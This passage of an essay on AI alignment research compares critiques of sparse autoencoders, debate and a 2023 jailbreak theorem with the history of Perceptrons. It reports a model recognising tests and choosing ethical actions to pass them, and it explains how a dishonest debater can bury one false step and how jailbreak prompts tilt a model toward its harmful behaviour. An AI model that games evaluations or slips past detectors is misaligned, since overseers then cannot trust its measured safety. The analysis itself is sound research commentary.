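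They found the opposite. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. A detector with a single latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it fitted the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

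The SAEs were useful in a different way, because they exposed a flaw in the data. One latent separated the two classes very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The team then corrected the data, which removed an accidental clue that the linear probe might have learned too, so the final comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs.

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though they kept SAEs as a tool. They said this experiment alone would not have been enough to justify this. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had found no general advantage for SAEs on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Two members of the DeepMind team were co-authors of that paper, so the result was not fully independent. Other groups had reported that simpler methods were better at steering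 a model's output and removing dangerous knowledge.

The team wrote that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field soon, "and plausibly never will". It also admitted that it could not tell whether current SAEs had failed because of fundamental flaws or fixable ones. If harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, even a perfect SAE would fail this test. But if the SAEs had learned the right concepts badly, better training could help.

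### How far the verdict spread

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, cited the result in arguing against the whole field. The version of their essay on the AI Frontiers website describes DeepMind as giving SAEs a lower priority, while the newsletter version, also dated 15 May 2025, describes it as giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. Only the website version matches the team's announcement, since the team planned to continue with other interpretability projects. In 1969, readers made a similar leap from the single-layer perceptron to neural networks in general.

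Hendrycks and Hiscott, however, cited failures by different methods, which count against an approach more than a single failure does. They noted that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network, barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. They also described a DeepMind study in which researchers spent months on one behaviour of a large model and found only a partial explanation.

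They also argued that no explanation of a model with terabytes of weights could be both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation, but a much weaker one against a tool that answers one question about a model, as the linear probe did. Hendrycks, like Minsky and Papert, had an alternative to promote. He works on representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons.

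Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the experiment was weaker evidence about SAEs than the team believed. He argued that even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into human concepts, a detector that used only a few of them might not work better on new prompts. In his view, the experiment tested whether relying on a few understandable concepts makes a classifier more robust, which is a broader claim about interpretability. He therefore thought some of the disappointment should extend beyond SAEs. When a simple method that ignores a model's inner workings does a job better, people have less need of interpretability for that job.

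A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it still counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs cannot. Both views can be right, because the result is good evidence about which tool to use for this job but weaker evidence about whether SAEs can find a model's concepts.

Peng and colleagues proposed a different boundary. They observed that in the failed tests, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or control. SAEs had done better when researchers did not know what to look for, for example, which properties of a headline predict how many people will click on it. This fits the question-mark episode. But Peng and colleagues drew the boundary after seeing results on both sides of it. Kantamneni and colleagues had also matched the SAEs with simpler methods at finding accidental patterns in data, so discovery tasks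 need strong comparisons too.

Later tests have strengthened part of the criticism. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Many researchers had judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, called the team's own reliance on such measures in 2024 a tactical error.

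By then the team had also given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks and turned to specific safety problems. Leo Gao replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that reports of the larger goal's death were "greatly exaggerated". He described small models, trained to have few connections, in which about half a dozen neurons and attention channels explain a simple behaviour. Earlier researchers had needed more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, to explain a behaviour of similar complexity. He acknowledged the comparison is imperfect because his group trained new models instead of explaining existing ones. Other researchers have moved from splitting up a model's activations to splitting up its weights, according to *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*.

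Work on SAEs has also continued, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of it, came out in October 2026. So researchers did not treat the question as settled, as they had after 1969. DeepMind's decision was also easier to defend than the verdict on neural networks, because the team had compared current SAEs directly with a working alternative and had left open the possibility of better SAEs.

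### Debate and hidden flaws

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge, such as a person, decides which has won. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping it would be easier to expose a lie than to defend one. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the judge can decide the remaining claim without checking the whole argument.

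The original proposal had theoretical support. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, an honest one can convince a limited judge of the right answer to some extremely hard questions. Real systems have limited computing power, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a resulting problem, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater may be able to break a false claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is wrong, so that neither debater can find the wrong one.

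*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses prime numbers as an example. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A prime number has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the debater splits the range of possible factors in half and claims that neither half contains one. The honest debater has to choose the half that does, and must do this nearly 1,000 times to narrow the range to a single number. If the honest debater makes one wrong choice, the remaining range contains no factors, and the dishonest debater wins.

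The honest debater can quickly show that the number is not prime, because there are tests that don't require finding a factor. But nobody knows a practical way to find factors this large with ordinary computers. The judge could run the test here, but many other questions have no such shortcut.

This is a serious objection to debates in which the honest side has to locate the flaw, but it does not rule out debates with different rules. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors changed the honest side's job. One system, the prover, still breaks the claim into smaller ones, but the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then has to show that one of the estimates is wrong.

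If one unknown step in a 100-step argument is false, the estimator can give each step a 99 per cent probability of being true. A prover who cannot tell which step is false gains nothing on average by challenging an estimate, because the challenge is like a bet at fair odds. The estimates still imply that about one step is false, which is enough to reject a conclusion that needs all 100.

The repair can also cause true conclusions to be rejected. An honest argument may have 100 essential steps too, and if the estimator can't distinguish it from a flawed one, it will give both the same estimates. The guarantee therefore requires a condition called stability. Roughly, the correct answer must have an argument whose conclusion still holds despite small errors in the estimates, for instance because several independent pieces of evidence support it. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win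 with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. The theorem is also about which strategies exist, and training may fail to find them, just as it fails to find weights for large parities. But the criticism led to a precise description of the obstacle, and then to a version of debate designed to avoid it. People who had proposed debate did much of this work, with Christiano helping to identify the problem and Irving helping to design the repair.

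### A theorem about jailbreaks

In 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues published a theorem under the title *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treated a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well. If the bad source has weight α, the model's probability for any text is

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊,

where *P*₋ is the probability under the bad source and *P*₊ the probability under the good one. Alignment training makes α small. But a prompt also changes the balance between the two sources, because the model continues the text in whatever way best fits what came before.

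Suppose an attacker can write sentences that are each ten times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by ten:

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad source if α is one in a million | If α is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
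| 12 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 15 | almost 100% | 99.9% |

If the bad source is made a million times rarer, the attacker needs only six more sentences. In general, the prompt's length grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Wolf and colleagues concluded that, within their framework, a method that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to prompts that bring the behaviour back. They saw the jailbreaks users were already finding as examples of this.

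The theorem assumes that the bad source has some weight to begin with, that the attacker can write a long enough prompt, and that each new sentence adds evidence for the bad source. It also assumes that the reply is only the model's continuation of the prompt.

Several common methods at least approximately satisfy these premises. The usual further training lowers α, so an attacker needs only a slightly longer prompt. A safety instruction at the start of the conversation counts as evidence for the good source, but enough sentences from the attacker can outweigh it.

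Other methods fall outside the theorem:

- **Removing the behaviour completely** would make α zero, and no amount of evidence can revive a source with no weight. In practice, it is hard to remove something completely or to confirm that nothing is left.
- **Limiting the length of prompts** stops the attacker from adding sentences. With sentences as effective as those in the table, though, a limit of 100 sentences would only help if α were far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.
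- **Training the model to expect attacks** can make the sentences less effective. If the good source also contains many harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, a harmful request is no longer strong evidence for the bad source. A sentence that is only 1.1 times as likely under the bad source has to be repeated in some form about 145 times to overcome odds of a million to one. If it is equally likely under both, it has no effect.
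- **Adding a separate filter** means that the user no longer sees whatever the model would have written. A linear probe like DeepMind's could block a request even when the model was ready to answer it.

These exceptions show that the title is broader than the theorem, much as Minsky and Papert's use of "perceptron" made their results sound broader than they were. They don't show that any method works, since an attacker may be able to find a prompt that fools both the model and the filter. The theorem is a serious warning to anyone who protects a model only with training and instructions, but it doesn't prove that every way of making language models safe must fail.

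### When one failure is enough

The lessons of *Perceptrons* so far carry over fairly well, but they help less when a safety method has to work in the worst case. One of the perceptrons described earlier computes parity correctly for all but one of about a million figures. For most purposes, that one error wouldn't matter. But if that figure switched off a safeguard, an attacker who could try figures freely would find it after about half a million attempts on average.

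Wolf and colleagues prove that a harmful prompt exists. This matters much more than the existence of weights that compute large parities, which is little help to an engineer who cannot find them. The people looking for a harmful prompt are attackers, and they only have to succeed once.

High average scores can therefore mislead. The linear probe's score of 0.999 means that it ranks a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one about once in a thousand comparisons. The probe had not been trained on the jailbreaks in the test, but people had designed them to fool language models, not the probe. An attacker who knew about the probe would look for prompts that it misses. Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly object that simple explanations leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

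How much a failure matters also depends on what the method is used for. A tool that searches for problems can be valuable even if it misses most of them, as long as people confirm what it finds. A tool used to certify that a system is safe has to find many more of them. Suppose an SAE finds 9 per cent of a model's features, as in the 2026 test on artificial data. If a dangerous feature is as hard to find as the others, the SAE will miss it 91 per cent of the time. People could still use the SAE to discover problems, but its failure to find a sign of deception would be almost no evidence that the model is honest.

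Developers can combine several imperfect methods. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases and their failures are independent, only one dangerous case in a thousand gets past all three. But the failures may not be independent, because an attack designed to get past one check may also get past the others, and a model that behaves well whenever it is being tested could defeat several at once.

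### The cost of trusting the wrong method

The worst likely result of misjudging neural networks after 1969 was a delay in developing them. But a developer who wrongly trusts an alignment technique may release a dangerous system, and the harm may be irreversible.

The evidence a developer needs before relying on a method depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If relying on a method that doesn't work is 99 times as bad as rejecting one that does, the developer should rely on a method only if the probability that it works is above 99 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent.

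Relying on a method should require a much higher standard than researching it. A technique with a 5 per cent chance of working should not be used to protect anything important, but it may well be worth a few researchers' time. People who read *Perceptrons* as a verdict on neural networks treated these two decisions as one. When researchers discover a new limit of an alignment technique, they should usually trust it less at once, even if the limit is also a reason to put more effort into a repair.

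Caution can also do harm. If developers are going to release a system anyway, refusing to use an imperfect check may leave the system with none. Widrow could stop working on hidden units and turn to a different problem that he knew how to solve, but a researcher who abandons an alignment technique still needs some way to make the system safe.

It is also harder to tell when a safety method has succeeded. Anyone could check the four outputs of the XOR network in 1986. Google DeepMind describes a harder case from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

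When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in the model's activations associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This result needs careful interpretation, because changing a model's activations can have side effects. Still, a developer who had accepted the original score would have overestimated how safe the model was. Before trusting a positive result about safety, one should therefore ask the same questions as for a negative one, including whether the test conditions match those in which people will use the system.

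### Less time for a revival

Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the experiments that made backpropagation famous. The delay was not disastrous, because the mathematics remained just as useful while people ignored it. An alignment technique, however, may be needed before developers build the systems it is meant to control.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It especially values results within two to five years, because it thinks artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) might arrive that soon. Debate researchers took about five years to get from describing the obfuscated arguments problem to the prover-estimator protocol, and even that would be slow on the team's shorter timelines.

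Suppose a repair for some technique exists, and researchers working on it have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year. They have an 83 per cent chance of finding it within 17 years, but only 41 per cent within five and 19 per cent within two. A shorter deadline therefore weakens the case for long projects. It also means that abandoning the right technique by mistake does more harm, because there may be no time to return to it.

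The DeepMind team responds to this by choosing problems it can test on current models and trying the simplest methods first. Gao worries that such methods will stop working without warning when models change, because nobody understands why they worked. He thinks a deeper understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems, or at least to help people foresee when a method will fail. The disagreement is partly about how much time is left. If it is only a few years, a detector that works now may be more useful than a theory finished too late, but if it is several decades, Gao's argument is much stronger. Since nobody knows which is true, it makes sense for some researchers to continue with approaches that most of the field has left.
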